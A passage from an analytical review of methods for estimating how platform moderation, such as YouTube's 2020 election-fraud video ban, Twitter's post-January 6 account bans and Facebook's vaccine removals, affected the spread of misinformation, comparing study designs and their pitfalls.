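where *S* is the number of false posts people try to publish, *k* is the share the platform leaves up, and *v* is the average number of views of a post that stays up. Say that without a policy people would publish 1,000 false posts with 10,000 views each, for 10 million views. With the policy, 300 of those posts never get made because their authors expect to lose them. The platform deletes half of the other 700 before anyone sees them, which leaves 350 posts and 3.5 million views.

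The total effect is a 65% reduction, from 10 million to 3.5 million. With posting held constant, the effect is a 50% reduction, because the platform stops half of whatever people post. A legislator deciding whether the rule should exist needs the total effect, while an engineer comparing two detection systems needs the effect with posting held constant, because the announcement deters the same people whichever system the company buys.

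The total effect can also be the smaller of the two. If uploaders respond to a removal by posting five copies of the video, *S* rises and cancels some of the policy's benefit.

A platform could measure the effect with posting held constant by temporarily taking no action on a random sample of violating posts and comparing their views with those of the posts it acted on, though that would be hard to defend in the week of an election. Posters wouldn't know which group their posts were in, so the experiment would miss deterrence. The platform would also have to leave the control group alone, which Facebook didn't do in its 2020 feed experiment. Outsiders who compare the weeks before and after an announcement can estimate the total effect, including deterrence, but their estimate also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks.

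An evaluator needs to subtract only the change in supply that the policy did not cause. Dividing views by the number of uploads removes the decline that would have happened anyway, but it also removes any decline the policy caused by deterring people from uploading. Upload counts can't separate the two.

YouTube's rules nearly made it possible to isolate the effect of deterrence, because the strikes began four weeks after the deletions. Deterrence should have been weak in December and stronger once the strikes began. But the attack on the Capitol came a day before the strikes, which makes their effects on supply hard to separate.

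### Comparing before with after

The simplest design takes the average before the policy as the counterfactual:

effect = (after − before) / before

It is valid only if the outcome would otherwise have stayed the same, which is rarely a safe assumption for claims about an election.

The choice of whom to follow can create a fall by itself. Cerulli and colleagues assembled data on 25 moderation actions on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, with three months of messages on either side of each action. They kept only users who had written at least ten messages in the affected forum during the three months before. In AskReddit, a huge general-interest forum, the action was the deletion of individual posts in June 2022, and messages from these users fell from 11.7 million to 7.3 million, or 37%. In The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters that Reddit quarantined in June 2019, they fell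 by only 21%. (A quarantine makes a forum harder to find and usually puts a warning in front of it.)

Scattered deletions are unlikely to have reduced activity on AskReddit more than a quarantine reduced it on The_Donald. Much of the 37% probably comes from how users were selected. Those active enough to be included could later post less or leave, but the newcomers who replaced them weren't counted. An election study that picks the 100 busiest fraud channels of November and follows them into January will have the same problem.

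### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses the trend before the policy, instead of the average, to estimate the counterfactual. The usual equation is

*Yₜ* = *a* + *bt* + *cDₜ* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*Dₜ* + *eₜ*

Here *t* is the week, *T* is the first week of the policy, *Dₜ* is 0 before the policy and 1 from week *T* onwards, and *eₜ* is noise. The terms *a* and *b* describe the trend before the policy. The level change, *c*, is how far the outcome jumps when the policy starts, and the slope change, *d*, is how much faster or slower it moves each week after that. After *k* weeks the estimated effect is *c* + *dk*.

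A false claim might get 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 million weekly views before a policy and 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 million after it. The average falls from 12 to 7 million, so a before-and-after comparison gives an estimated effect of a 42% reduction. An interrupted time series gives an estimate of zero, because views were already falling by a million a week and continued to fall at that rate. If the later figures were 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 million, the estimate would be a level change of −2 million. If they were 9, 7.5, 6, 4.5 and 3 million, it would be a slope change of −0.5 million a week, with no level change.

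The expected change depends on the policy. Deleting every existing fraud video overnight should produce a sudden drop. A ban like YouTube's, which left earlier uploads in place, should mostly affect the slope of the trend, as the old videos become outdated and nobody can replace them.

The main assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the policy. But views of claims about a finished election seldom fall in a straight line. If views halve each week, from 16 to 8 to 4 million, a straight line fitted to those three points predicts about −2.7 million the following week. If the halving simply continues, the actual figure will be 2 million, and the policy will seem to have increased views. Using the logarithm of views fixes this mistake, since steady halving is a straight line on a log scale, but it doesn't help when other events change the trend.

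This design is hard to apply to YouTube's ban, because the ban came only 36 days after the election. Fraud claims surged during those days, so there was no stable trend to extend.

### Placebo dates and the Weibo study

One way to find out whether a projected trend can be trusted is to run the same analysis on dates when nothing happened. If the method finds large "effects" on those placebo dates, a large effect on the real date doesn't mean much. With *n* placebo dates, of which *m* produce an effect at least as big as the real one, a simple measure of how unusual the real result is would be

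*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*)

If 3 of 19 placebo dates show a fall as big as the real one, *p* is 4/20, or 0.20, and most researchers would not treat the result as evidence of an effect.

A study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, shows why this check is useful, although it concerns neither elections nor removal. Weibo users can write corrections, called annotations, which the company reviews before displaying them on posts. From 7 May 2025, Weibo paid 5 to 50 yuan for eligible annotations it approved. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the 90 days before that date with the 90 days after. It extended the earlier trend forward, allowing for differences between days of the week and for the tendency of one unusual day to follow another. The simple changes in the table are calculated from the before and after averages.

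| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without the payments | Simple change | Gap from projection (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +350% | +139.5% (84.5 to 220.4) |
| Annotations displayed | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | +139% | −16.5% (−38.0 to 18.6) |
| Comments | 124.3 | 146.3 | 382.5 | +18% | −61.7% (−73.7 to −39.3) |

Comments rose by 18%, but by the model's estimate they were 61.7% lower than they would have been without the policy. That figure depends entirely on the projection that comments would otherwise have tripled in three months.

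The interval for comments is far from zero, but it measures only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right. Lin and colleagues interpret the estimate cautiously because their placebo checks showed that comments had been more variable before the payments began. The clearest departures in those checks were the rises in annotations and active contributors, and the fall in likes, comments and reposts per annotation.

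Placebo dates are limited because they are ordinary days. YouTube started its ban just after certification, and a quiet day in September can't show how certification alone would have affected fraud videos. To estimate that effect, an evaluator needs a comparison group that went through the same events without the ban.

### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change on the platform with the policy to the change on a platform without one. Platform A bans false claims about an election and Platform B does not:

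| Weekly views of false claims | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A (ban) | 10 million | 4 million | −60% |
| Platform B (no ban) | 5 million | 3 million | −40% |

A before-and-after comparison credits the ban with a 60% fall. But views on Platform B fell by 40% without any ban. Had Platform A followed the same course, its views would have fallen from 10 to 6 million. It had 4 million, which is 33% lower. The formula is

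effect = (*A* after / *A* before) / (*B* after / *B* before) − 1

or (4/10) / (3/5) − 1 = −33%.

This assumes that the two platforms would have changed by the same *percentage*. The version in many textbooks assumes that they would have changed by the same *amount*:

effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

That gives (4 − 10) − (3 − 5) = −4 million views. Without the ban, Platform A would have gone from 10 to 8 million views, so its actual 4 million is 50% lower. Percentages usually make more sense for fading claims on platforms of different sizes, but an evaluator who could choose the method after seeing the results could report either 33% or 50%. Data from the weeks before the policy can help settle which method to use by showing whether views on the two platforms had been moving by similar percentages or similar amounts.

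The comparison also fails if the ban affects Platform B. Imagine that 1 million of Platform B's remaining 3 million views went to channels that Platform A had banned. Without those channels, Platform B's views would have fallen from 5 to 2 million, which is also 60%. Platform A's expected figure is then 10 × 2/5 = 4 million, exactly what it had. The ban achieved nothing on Platform A, and the 33% "effect" came from counting its former channels as part of Platform B's natural trend. (Platform A's viewers must have found other videos making the same claims.)

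People banned from one platform do turn up on others, so an evaluator has to identify which posters on the comparison platform came from the one being evaluated. *Beyond Twitter*, an Election Integrity Partnership study of people who had spread voter-fraud claims in 2020, found that most were still active on social media in 2022, and that most kept a significant presence even if Twitter had permanently suspended them. To track such movement, Cerulli and colleagues record what the same users did inside and outside the moderated forum, before and after the moderation action.

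A ban can also reduce misinformation on the comparison platform. If Platform B's users mostly share links to Platform A's videos, deleting the videos will cut views on both, and the comparison will understate the ban's effect. A staggered start within one platform, like the roll-out of Community Notes, lets researchers compare groups that are more alike, though users in different groups still see each other's posts.

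### YouTube's ban and the links on Twitter and Facebook

The best-known evidence in favour of YouTube's ban is an analysis of YouTube links on Twitter and Facebook, which New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) shared with the *New York Times* in October 2021. CSMaP's list of its own reports, *Reports & Analysis*, does not include this analysis, and news accounts disagree about both the numbers and the denominators.

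The fullest account is Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Election Conspiracies Ban Slashed Spread Of Misinformation On Twitter And Facebook* (2021). Wenn (2023) later covered the findings for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation*. KnowTechie's *YouTube’s updated misinformation policies led to less bullshit on Facebook and Twitter* has a third set of figures.

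| Account | Twitter figures | Stated denominator on Twitter | Facebook figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubefilter | About 30% before the ban | Election-related videos shared on Twitter | 18% of all videos shared before the ban, 4% by 7 January |
| Tubefilter, later dates | Under 20% by 21 December, under 5% by 20 January | Election-fraud claims on Twitter | |
| Wenn | Under 20% by 21 December, about 5% by Inauguration Day | All election-related content on Twitter | "Similar trends" |
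| KnowTechie | 35% on 8 December, 7% by the end of January | Election-related posts | 16%, then 2% |

The same percentage would mean very different things with these denominators. If the figures were shares of all fraud claims on Twitter, as in Tubefilter's later dates, they could have fallen because people had switched from YouTube to other sources, even if there were as many fraud claims as ever.

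Judging by the method, the denominator was more likely posts linking to YouTube videos about the election. According to Tubefilter, the researchers took a random 10% of tweets and Facebook posts each day, kept the ones with YouTube links, and checked whether the linked videos contained election misinformation. This is also the only reading that gives believable numbers, since fraud videos can hardly have been 18% of all the videos on Facebook or 30% of everything on Twitter about the election. On this reading, about three in ten of the YouTube election videos shared on Twitter promoted fraud claims before the ban, and fewer than one in twenty did by 20 January.

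Measuring fraud videos as a proportion of all election videos shared controls for changes in overall interest. If people share 300 fraud videos and 700 other election videos in one week, and half as many of each a month later, the proportion stays at 30%. The raw count of fraud videos halves, which an analyst might wrongly attribute to YouTube's policy.

The percentage of fraud videos doesn't control for changes in the other election videos. A fall from 30% to 20% means that for every 100 other election videos, the number of fraud videos dropped from 43 to 25. That could happen without any fall in fraud videos if people shared 71% more of the others. December had plenty of other election news, including the Electoral College vote and the Senate run-offs in Georgia. But a fall from 30% to 5% without fewer fraud videos would take about eight times as many other videos, which is hard to believe.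 So by late January, people were almost certainly sharing fewer of YouTube's fraud videos relative to its other election videos.

The share could also have fallen because people lost interest in fraud claims specifically, rather than because of the ban. According to Tubefilter, Megan Brown, who worked on the analysis, said that YouTube may have eliminated many of the videos people would have shared, or that interest may have dropped as Biden's win became more certain. She told Wenn that the findings were observational and could not confirm a direct link with the policy, although Tubefilter's headline credited the ban with the drop.

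The order of events narrows the possible causes a little. Tubefilter's Facebook figure had already fallen to 4% by 7 January, the day YouTube announced strikes, so strikes can't explain that fall. The attack on the Capitol the day before can't explain much of it either, unless most of the drop came in a single day. On Twitter, the fall to under 20% also came before January. The main remaining alternatives to YouTube's deletions are certification and the Electoral College vote of 14 December.

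The later Twitter figures are much weaker evidence. Between 21 December and 20 January, Congress confirmed the result, rioters attacked the Capitol, YouTube introduced strikes, and Twitter banned Trump and many other accounts. Those bans alone would have removed some of the people who had been sharing the videos.

Tubefilter and KnowTechie both date the ban to 8 December, and Tubefilter reports that the sharing of conspiracy videos "dropped sharply" that day. But YouTube's announcement refers to the 8 December deadline as "yesterday" and applies to videos uploaded from the 9th. If the drop began on the 8th, it coincided with the deadline and came before the ban. The accounts may have the date wrong by a day, but even then a ban on new uploads should not produce a sudden drop, because people could still share all the older fraud videos.

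The centre could use those older videos to run a test on its existing data. If deletions caused the decline, links to new fraud videos should have fallen sharply while links to earlier ones declined at their usual pace. For example, two-week-old fraud videos should have lost their audience about as fast as they did in November. If links to the earlier videos suddenly declined faster too, people were probably losing interest. The test would be imperfect because some people who couldn't find a new fraud video would have shared an old one.

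Links to other websites provide another comparison. According to Platformer's *How YouTube failed the 2020 election test*, the Election Integrity Partnership had found that YouTube was the third most linked site in misinformation tweets, after the right-wing news sites Gateway Pundit and Breitbart. YouTube's rules didn't apply to either. If links to their fraud stories fell as fast as links to YouTube's fraud videos between 8 and 21 December, the ban would deserve little credit for the drop. If links to their stories held steady or increased, the ban would look more effective at reducing YouTube's part in the problem, though some of the people sharing those stories might have switched from YouTube.

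The analysis would have missed any switch from YouTube to Rumble, because it included only posts with YouTube links. Right Side Broadcasting Network, which had announced it was leaving for Rumble, was one of the channels whose fraud videos people shared most. Each of its videos that moved to Rumble would have lowered the share on Twitter, even if just as many people watched it on Rumble.

Deleted videos could also have lowered the share, as they can in any prevalence sample. In *Online Data and the Insurrection*, Brown warns that this kind of data is ephemeral because users and platforms remove it. If the team dropped dead links, its share would have fallen after 9 December even if people had posted just as many links to fraud videos as before. It is unclear from the news accounts how soon the team labelled the videos.

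YouTube's deletions must explain part of the decline, since nobody can watch a deleted video by clicking a link in a tweet. We can't tell from the published percentages whether that part is most of the decline or very little of it.

### What happened when YouTube lifted the ban

YouTube lifted the ban on 2 June 2023, which provided another test. If the ban had been holding back a large supply of such videos, they should have returned. But June 2023 was also a much quieter time than December 2020, with no election result to certify.

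Pisharody and colleagues looked for a change in 11 outcomes on YouTube, Facebook, Telegram and Google. For most of the daily counts they used a regression discontinuity, which is similar to an interrupted time series but relies on the days nearest the policy date. This helps because less has time to change in a few days than in several months. They searched YouTube for phrases that people use to deny election results and counted the videos posted each day. They estimated a drop of 46 videos a day at the policy date, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and found no clear change in the number of channels posting them.

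Some of these tests were too weak to rule out an important increase. Search interest on YouTube rose by an estimated 25%, with a 95% interval from a 17% fall to a 155% rise. Only 0.081% of the 766,168 sampled Facebook posts, about ten a day, contained one of the phrases, so a modest increase would have been hard to detect. The researchers counted YouTube videos only through the fifth page of search results, which could have hidden growth in the most popular phrases. They also counted videos rather than views, so a few very popular new videos would have barely changed the count.

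The only statistically significant result came from 90 conspiracy and far-right groups on Telegram, where discussion of election conspiracies declined after YouTube lifted the ban. That analysis compared the whole period before 2 June with the whole period after it. As Pisharody and colleagues point out, the decline had started before the policy changed, so it is not evidence about the effect of lifting the ban.

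They conclude that allowing the videos back had little short-term effect once YouTube had pushed them to the margins. They attribute this to many creators having spent two years building audiences elsewhere and having little reason to start again on YouTube, which did not restore their old videos or accounts. Claims about upcoming elections also remained against the rules, and interest may have been low because no major election was near.

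The lack of a rebound doesn't show what the ban achieved in December 2020. It could mean that the ban had permanently driven away the people making fraud videos, or that hardly anyone still wanted to make them. Brown had told Wenn that misinformation would probably spread in 2024 much as it had in 2020 if YouTube didn't moderate it, but the data can't test that prediction because they end in the summer and autumn of 2023.

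### Signs that a claimed effect is really a change in supply

- Views of false claims were already falling before the policy began, and they fell no faster afterwards.
- The policy started within days of a certification, a court ruling, an outbreak of violence or a peak in the claims themselves.
- Similar falsehoods that the policy didn't cover, such as older videos or articles on other websites, declined just as quickly.
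- The fall began before the platform started enforcing the rule, or was far larger than its deletions, demotions and any plausible deterrence could explain.
- The platform reports a falling percentage, but the number of false posts held steady while other election posts increased.
- The same analysis finds equally large "effects" on dates when the platform changed nothing.
- The false claims that disappeared from one platform appeared on the comparison platform, or came back under different wording.
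- The researchers changed their data source, search terms or definition of misinformation near the policy date, or collected the earlier posts only after the platform had deleted some of them.

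## Removing posts and banning accounts

In the week after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's. The effect of these bans is easier to measure than that of YouTube's ban of December 2020, because they all came within a few days and researchers could compare tweets from nearly 600,000 Americans before and after. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that misinformation fell among both the banned users and the people who had followed them, but they could not tell how much of the fall the bans had caused.

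### Twitter's bans of January 2021

The researchers followed a panel of 599,686 US users who had each posted at least one link during the 2020 election cycle. According to *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024), they had matched the accounts to voter registration records to check that the users were real people. Twitter banned 1,361 of these users between 8 and 12 January.

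Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* reports that those 1,361 people had shared 24.13% of the panel's misinformation. They made up only about 0.2% of the panel, so the average banned user had shared roughly 140 times as much as the average user whom Twitter left alone. (Scimex also attributes 4.35% of all content on Twitter to them, which is hardly possible for 1,361 people. It may be their share of the panel's tweets.)

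Misinformation here means links to websites known for spreading it. The measure therefore includes links on any topic, such as vaccines, and misses false claims about the election that people typed out without a link.

One of the team's two designs was a regression discontinuity at the date of the bans. *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection* (Esterling, 2022), a talk by one of the researchers, lists the groups they tested: the banned users, their followers, "supersharers" of misinformation, and people who spread the QAnon conspiracy theory. The other design, difference-in-differences, compared the change among followers of banned accounts with the change among other users.

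After the bans, the panel posted an average of 103 fewer tweets with misinformation links a day. Of the users who kept their accounts, 26.4% had followed at least one banned account. According to Danelski, these followers had shared more misinformation links than other people in the panel before the bans, but fewer than the panel's average afterwards.

Many heavy sharers whom Twitter had not banned also left. The panel included about 600 supersharers, the top 0.1% of misinformation sharers in the months before the attack, and their number fell by more than half. The number of QAnon sharers fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Some of this decline was probably inevitable because the researchers had picked people at their most active, but two weeks is very little time for two-thirds of a group to drift away.

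### Why the size of the effect is unknown

Twitter banned the accounts between two and six days after the attack on the Capitol. A regression discontinuity therefore measures the combined effect of the bans and everything else that changed that week. Some people who had been sharing fraud claims may have stopped because the violence shocked them or because they feared the police. Congress had also confirmed Joe Biden's win, so there was less left to dispute.

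Comparing followers with other users removes any effect that the attack had on both groups equally. But people who followed the banned accounts probably cared more about the "stolen" election than other users did, so the attack may have changed their behaviour more. Suppose followers shared 40% fewer misinformation links after the bans and everyone else shared 10% fewer. The comparison would suggest that the bans cut followers' sharing by 33% (0.6/0.9 − 1). But if the attack alone would have cut followers' sharing by 25%, the bans cut it by only a further 20% (0.6/0.75 − 1). Nobody knows what the attack alone would have done, because the bans came soon after it.

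Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection*, report that the sharing of misinformation fell immediately after Trump won in 2016. After the 2020 election, it stayed fairly high for two months, then dropped sharply when Twitter acted. This pattern rules out a gradual loss of interest in the election as the explanation for the drop.

We can be fairly confident that the bans reduced the total amount of misinformation the panel shared. The banned users had shared a quarter of it, so the total had to fall unless others replaced all of that. The 24% is a rough starting point for estimating the size of the effect. The true effect would be larger if the bans also led followers to share less, and smaller if the remaining users found other misinformation to share.

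### Facebook's anti-vaccine pages

On Facebook, other posts do seem to have replaced the ones removed. In late 2020, the company began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that repeatedly made them. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) tracked 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines. (Only administrators can post on a page, but any member can post in a group.) The study used data from the year before 15 November 2020 to project what would have happened without the policy, then compared that projection with what happened over the next 15 months. Pro-vaccine pages and groups served as a comparison.

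The table shows the difference from the projection, with 95% intervals. Engagement is the total number of likes, other reactions, comments and shares.

| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% (−55 to −47) | −27% (−72 to +90) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% (−73 to −62) | +33% (+5 to +69) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% (−33 to −24) | −22% (−31 to −12) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (−8 to +45) | +9% (−3 to +23) |

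Anti-vaccine groups had about a third of the projected number of posts but a third more engagement than projected, so each remaining post got about four times as much engagement as expected (1.33/0.32). In terms of the earlier formula for views, *V* = *S* × *k* × *v*, the policy cut the number of posts that stayed up, but *v*, the audience for each post, seems to have grown enough to make up for it.

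Removal can work on every individual post and still fail overall. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are dangerous can open another group after losing one. Broniatowski and colleagues' simulation of Facebook matched the real data best when they assumed that removals moved this demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it. Facebook also made moving easy, because anti-vaccine pages linked to each other. Some pages and groups posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so deleting one copy left others up. This coordinated posting fell to 41% of its expected level, but new groups formed and reconnected clusters that Facebook had broken apart.

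The evidence is weaker for pages than for groups. The interval for engagement with anti-vaccine pages runs from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, so the study could have missed a large reduction. Even for groups, the increase was not significant when the researchers compared it with the change in pro-vaccine groups. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because a smaller but keener audience can produce more likes than a large, indifferent one.

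### How far the vaccine result applies to elections

Demand for information about vaccines was rising just as Facebook began removing posts, because the first COVID-19 vaccines had arrived, and the audience had more than a year to find other sources. Interest in a disputed vote count usually peaks within weeks and then fades, so a removal policy that holds back fraud claims for a month may be enough for an election, even if the audience would eventually have found other sources.

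Election claims may also depend more on a few famous people. If a candidate says the count was rigged, a stranger who repeats it is a poor substitute. But demand for fraud claims is strongest in the days after a close vote, when a platform is most likely to be deleting them. Facebook's pages and groups also work the same way whatever people discuss in them. The mechanism probably carries over to elections, but there is no good reason to expect effects of the same size.

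*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is about vaccine tweets, but it is more directly comparable with McCabe and colleagues' study because it covers the same Twitter bans. The researchers sorted accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. After the bans, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community around Trump's account fell to 14% of the projected level. But from March 2021 until late 2022, the odds rose to 3.6 times the projected level for right-wing influencers and 2.7 times for right-wing commentators. These communities also got more retweets per follower, and the websites they linked to became less reliable.

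The researchers conclude that banning accounts "appears to be counterproductive", but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Vaccine mandates and many other events during those 21 months gave right-wing accounts reasons to tweet about vaccines, and elsewhere the researchers describe their results only as associations consistent with an ineffective policy. The finding still exposes a gap in the case for the bans, because McCabe and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from the days around the bans, and other accounts could have taken over the banned users' audience by the next election.

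### How quickly a post uses up its audience

Deleting a post prevents only the views it would have had later. Rizoiu and Schneider (2023), in *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content*, measure this with a post's half-life, the time it takes to trigger half of the further posts it will ever trigger. According to estimates from around 2023, a post's half-life was 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube.

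If a post's audience keeps halving at the same rate, the share still to come after time *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. This is the most that a removal at that moment could save:

| | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Facebook | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Instagram | 97% | 44% | 0.3% |
| YouTube | Over 99% | 92% | 58% |

A rule that platforms must delete election falsehoods within 24 hours would therefore do a lot on YouTube and almost nothing on Twitter. Tessa and colleagues found a 45-day delay in LinkedIn's mass action against election comments, which was far too long because a LinkedIn post had a half-life of about a day.

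The table understates how much late removal can prevent when a post sets off chains of other posts. Rizoiu and Schneider estimate that moderation after 24 hours can still prevent up to 50% of a post's harmful offspring, because those posts can set off more posts. The 50% figure is their best case, and faster removal always prevented more. Individual posts can also differ from the average. X could have removed the fake video of James Talarico half a day late and still prevented nearly all of its views, because few people saw it until larger accounts shared it.

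Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, measured how long platforms actually take. They used the EU's database of moderation decisions for 2024 and included only content that a platform had classified as illegal. Most election misinformation would not qualify, but the delays give some idea of how fast platforms find things. The average time between publication and removal was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. (About 92% of the YouTube records concerned copyright. For hate speech, YouTube's average was 12 days.)

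They estimated these averages by assuming that the share of posts still online after time *t* follows

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the average delay. If *τ* is one day, 37% of the posts are still up after a day and 5% after three days. The real data contained more very long delays than this curve predicts, so the averages are probably too low.

Truong and colleagues simulated about 10,000 accounts posting and resharing messages, and varied how quickly illegal messages were removed. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal eliminated at least 95% of the illegal content and its views. With an average delay of one day, views of illegal content fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no noticeable difference. The model showed people only what the accounts they followed had posted or reshared, so it is weak evidence about TikTok's For You feed or YouTube's recommendations,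 which can show an old video to new viewers.

Legal deadlines may not shorten these delays much. Germany used to require platforms to remove "obviously illegal" posts within 24 hours, but such deadlines start when somebody reports a post. Platforms say they already typically respond to reports within a day, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the post. An auditor should therefore measure the time from publication to removal, and preferably also how many views the post had by then.

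### What old datasets leave out

Before banning anyone, a platform can estimate the benefit by taking last year's posts, excluding those from the worst accounts and counting what remains. The 24% from the Twitter panel is an estimate of this kind, which researchers call static because it assumes that everyone else would have posted exactly the same things.

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with a simulated social network in *If It Looks Like a User*. They fitted it to 819,952 real tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines in Italy, then created 30 networks of 50,000 users each. On day 186 of 306, they banned the five users whom a detection method ranked as the worst spreaders of low-quality content. For the static estimate, they ran the same networks without a ban, then deleted those five users' posts from day 186 onwards.

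| Detection method | Static fall in low-quality share | Fall when others could react | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index (a score that favours recent activity) | 7.5 points | 5.9 points | 21% |
| Random Forest (a machine-learning model) | 7.4 points | 6.6 points | 12% |

In the live simulation, the banned users' posts disappeared from the remaining users' feeds, so those users reshared low-quality content from other people instead. The static method can't count those reshares because they never happened in the original data. The result for Random Forest is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05). Two weaker detection methods showed no clear gap, but removing the users they flagged made hardly any difference.

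Verdolotti and colleagues recommend treating a static estimate as an upper bound. That holds in their simulation, where nobody can quit, join or be frightened by a ban. On Twitter itself, followers of banned users shared less and many supersharers left. If the bans caused even part of that, the true benefit could have been larger than the static estimate. The simulation is good evidence that people fill some of the gap left by bans, but an auditor can't use its 12% and 21% to correct estimates for another platform.

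A static estimate also depends heavily on which accounts the analyst deletes. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) modelled the spread of misinformation around the 2020 US election. It points out that a large account that regularly shares false stories within five minutes of their start matters far more than a small account that joins hours later. Even so, enough small accounts might keep a story going without the large ones. Ranking accounts only by how many falsehoods they posted would miss both effects.

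### Where banned users go

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that McCabe and colleagues' paper was methodologically strong but gave an incomplete picture. A fall in misinformation on Twitter could come with a rise elsewhere. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* that Gab, BitChute and Parler, which have looser rules, welcomed the users the large platforms had banned.

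Some banned users become committed to their new platform. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, 2023) studied Gettr, a Twitter imitation that launched in July 2021. They identified 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned and 1,588 who still used both sites. On an average day, 53% of the banned group were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the group that used both, and the banned users also stayed on Gettr longer. Claims of fraud in the 2020 election were more prominent on Gettr than in the tweets of people who used both sites.

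The study doesn't show how many banned users migrate, because it includes only those who went to Gettr and not those who gave up after losing their Twitter accounts. Gettr's audience was also much less active, with only about 4% of unverified users active on a given day.

Suppose a banned channel had a million views a week on Twitter and now gets 150,000 on Gettr. A study of Twitter alone would report that the ban eliminated all of its views, when the real reduction was 85%. The study would also miss any change in who was watching. The 150,000 views might come mostly from convinced believers, while people who used to come across the channel by accident no longer see it. That would be a gain if the aim is to stop false claims from reaching new people, but less of one if the fear is that a small group will turn violent.

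*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people looked up banned influencers on Google and Wikipedia, to avoid having to track every platform. The study examined 165 bans of 101 people and compared those who had just lost an account with those who would lose one later. After 12 months, the bans had reduced Google searches by an estimated 63% (95% interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views by 43% (24% to 57%). Temporary bans reduced attention too, and the effect seemed larger for people banned for misinformation.

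These are the best figures available on what happens across the whole internet, and they suggest that displacement usually falls well short of offsetting a ban's effect. They have two weaknesses as evidence about elections. First, platforms tend to ban people at the height of a controversy, when attention would soon have dropped anyway, and comparing them with people who had not yet reached that point may not fully correct for this. Second, searches measure interest in a person, not belief in a claim. A follower who has joined an influencer's Telegram channel doesn't need to search for the name, and fraud claims can spread without the person who made them famous.

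Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also review earlier studies of migration. One found that Telegram grew very rapidly at the same time as other platforms were banning far-right figures en masse. In others, users who moved from Reddit or Twitter to less regulated sites became more toxic there. Some people then used both kinds of site and brought hostile behaviour back to the more regulated ones. So a study of one platform can miss misinformation that moves elsewhere and fail to recognise some of what returns. According to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, researchers have reached no consensus on whether banning accounts works, partly because they disagree about how to count these effects.

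An election audit could follow a fixed list of false claims across several platforms, including those where banned users say they are going, and add up the views. Counting links to other platforms takes little work and gives early warning that activity is moving there. After Facebook's vaccine policy began, links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in the pages and groups that Broniatowski and colleagues tracked.

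### Whether bans deter anyone

*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots and Humans* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of deterrence. Specific deterrence discourages someone the platform has punished from doing the same thing again. General deterrence discourages other people who see or hear about the punishment.

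Researchers studied about a decade of health misinformation on Twitter, during which the company introduced removals, warnings and limits on visibility. Most of these measures seem to have had lasting effects on the number and activity of bots, automated accounts that imitate people, but the researchers found no clear deterrent effect on humans.

Twitter was also deleting bots, so a fall in their number may not mean that anyone was deterred. An auditor could test for deterrence by counting how many new bots people create after a crackdown. If that number falls, operators have probably been discouraged. If operators create as many as before and the platform deletes them sooner, the number of active bots will stay down only as long as enforcement continues.

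The result for humans may not apply to elections. Karami and colleagues studied health misinformation because health myths persist for years, whereas political misinformation often surges around an event and then fades. Someone who wants to trick a few thousand people out of voting may be easier to deter than someone who believes in a false cancer cure. But most people who share claims of a stolen election presumably believe them too, and they may see a ban as proof that they were right.

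Deterrence could also explain why followers of the accounts banned in January 2021 shared less misinformation, but a simpler explanation is that they had less of it to retweet. In that case, the fall should be mostly in retweets, whereas fear of a ban should also have reduced the misinformation links they posted themselves. Scimex's account of the results mentions only retweets, which fits the simpler explanation better.

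### The cost of wrong removals

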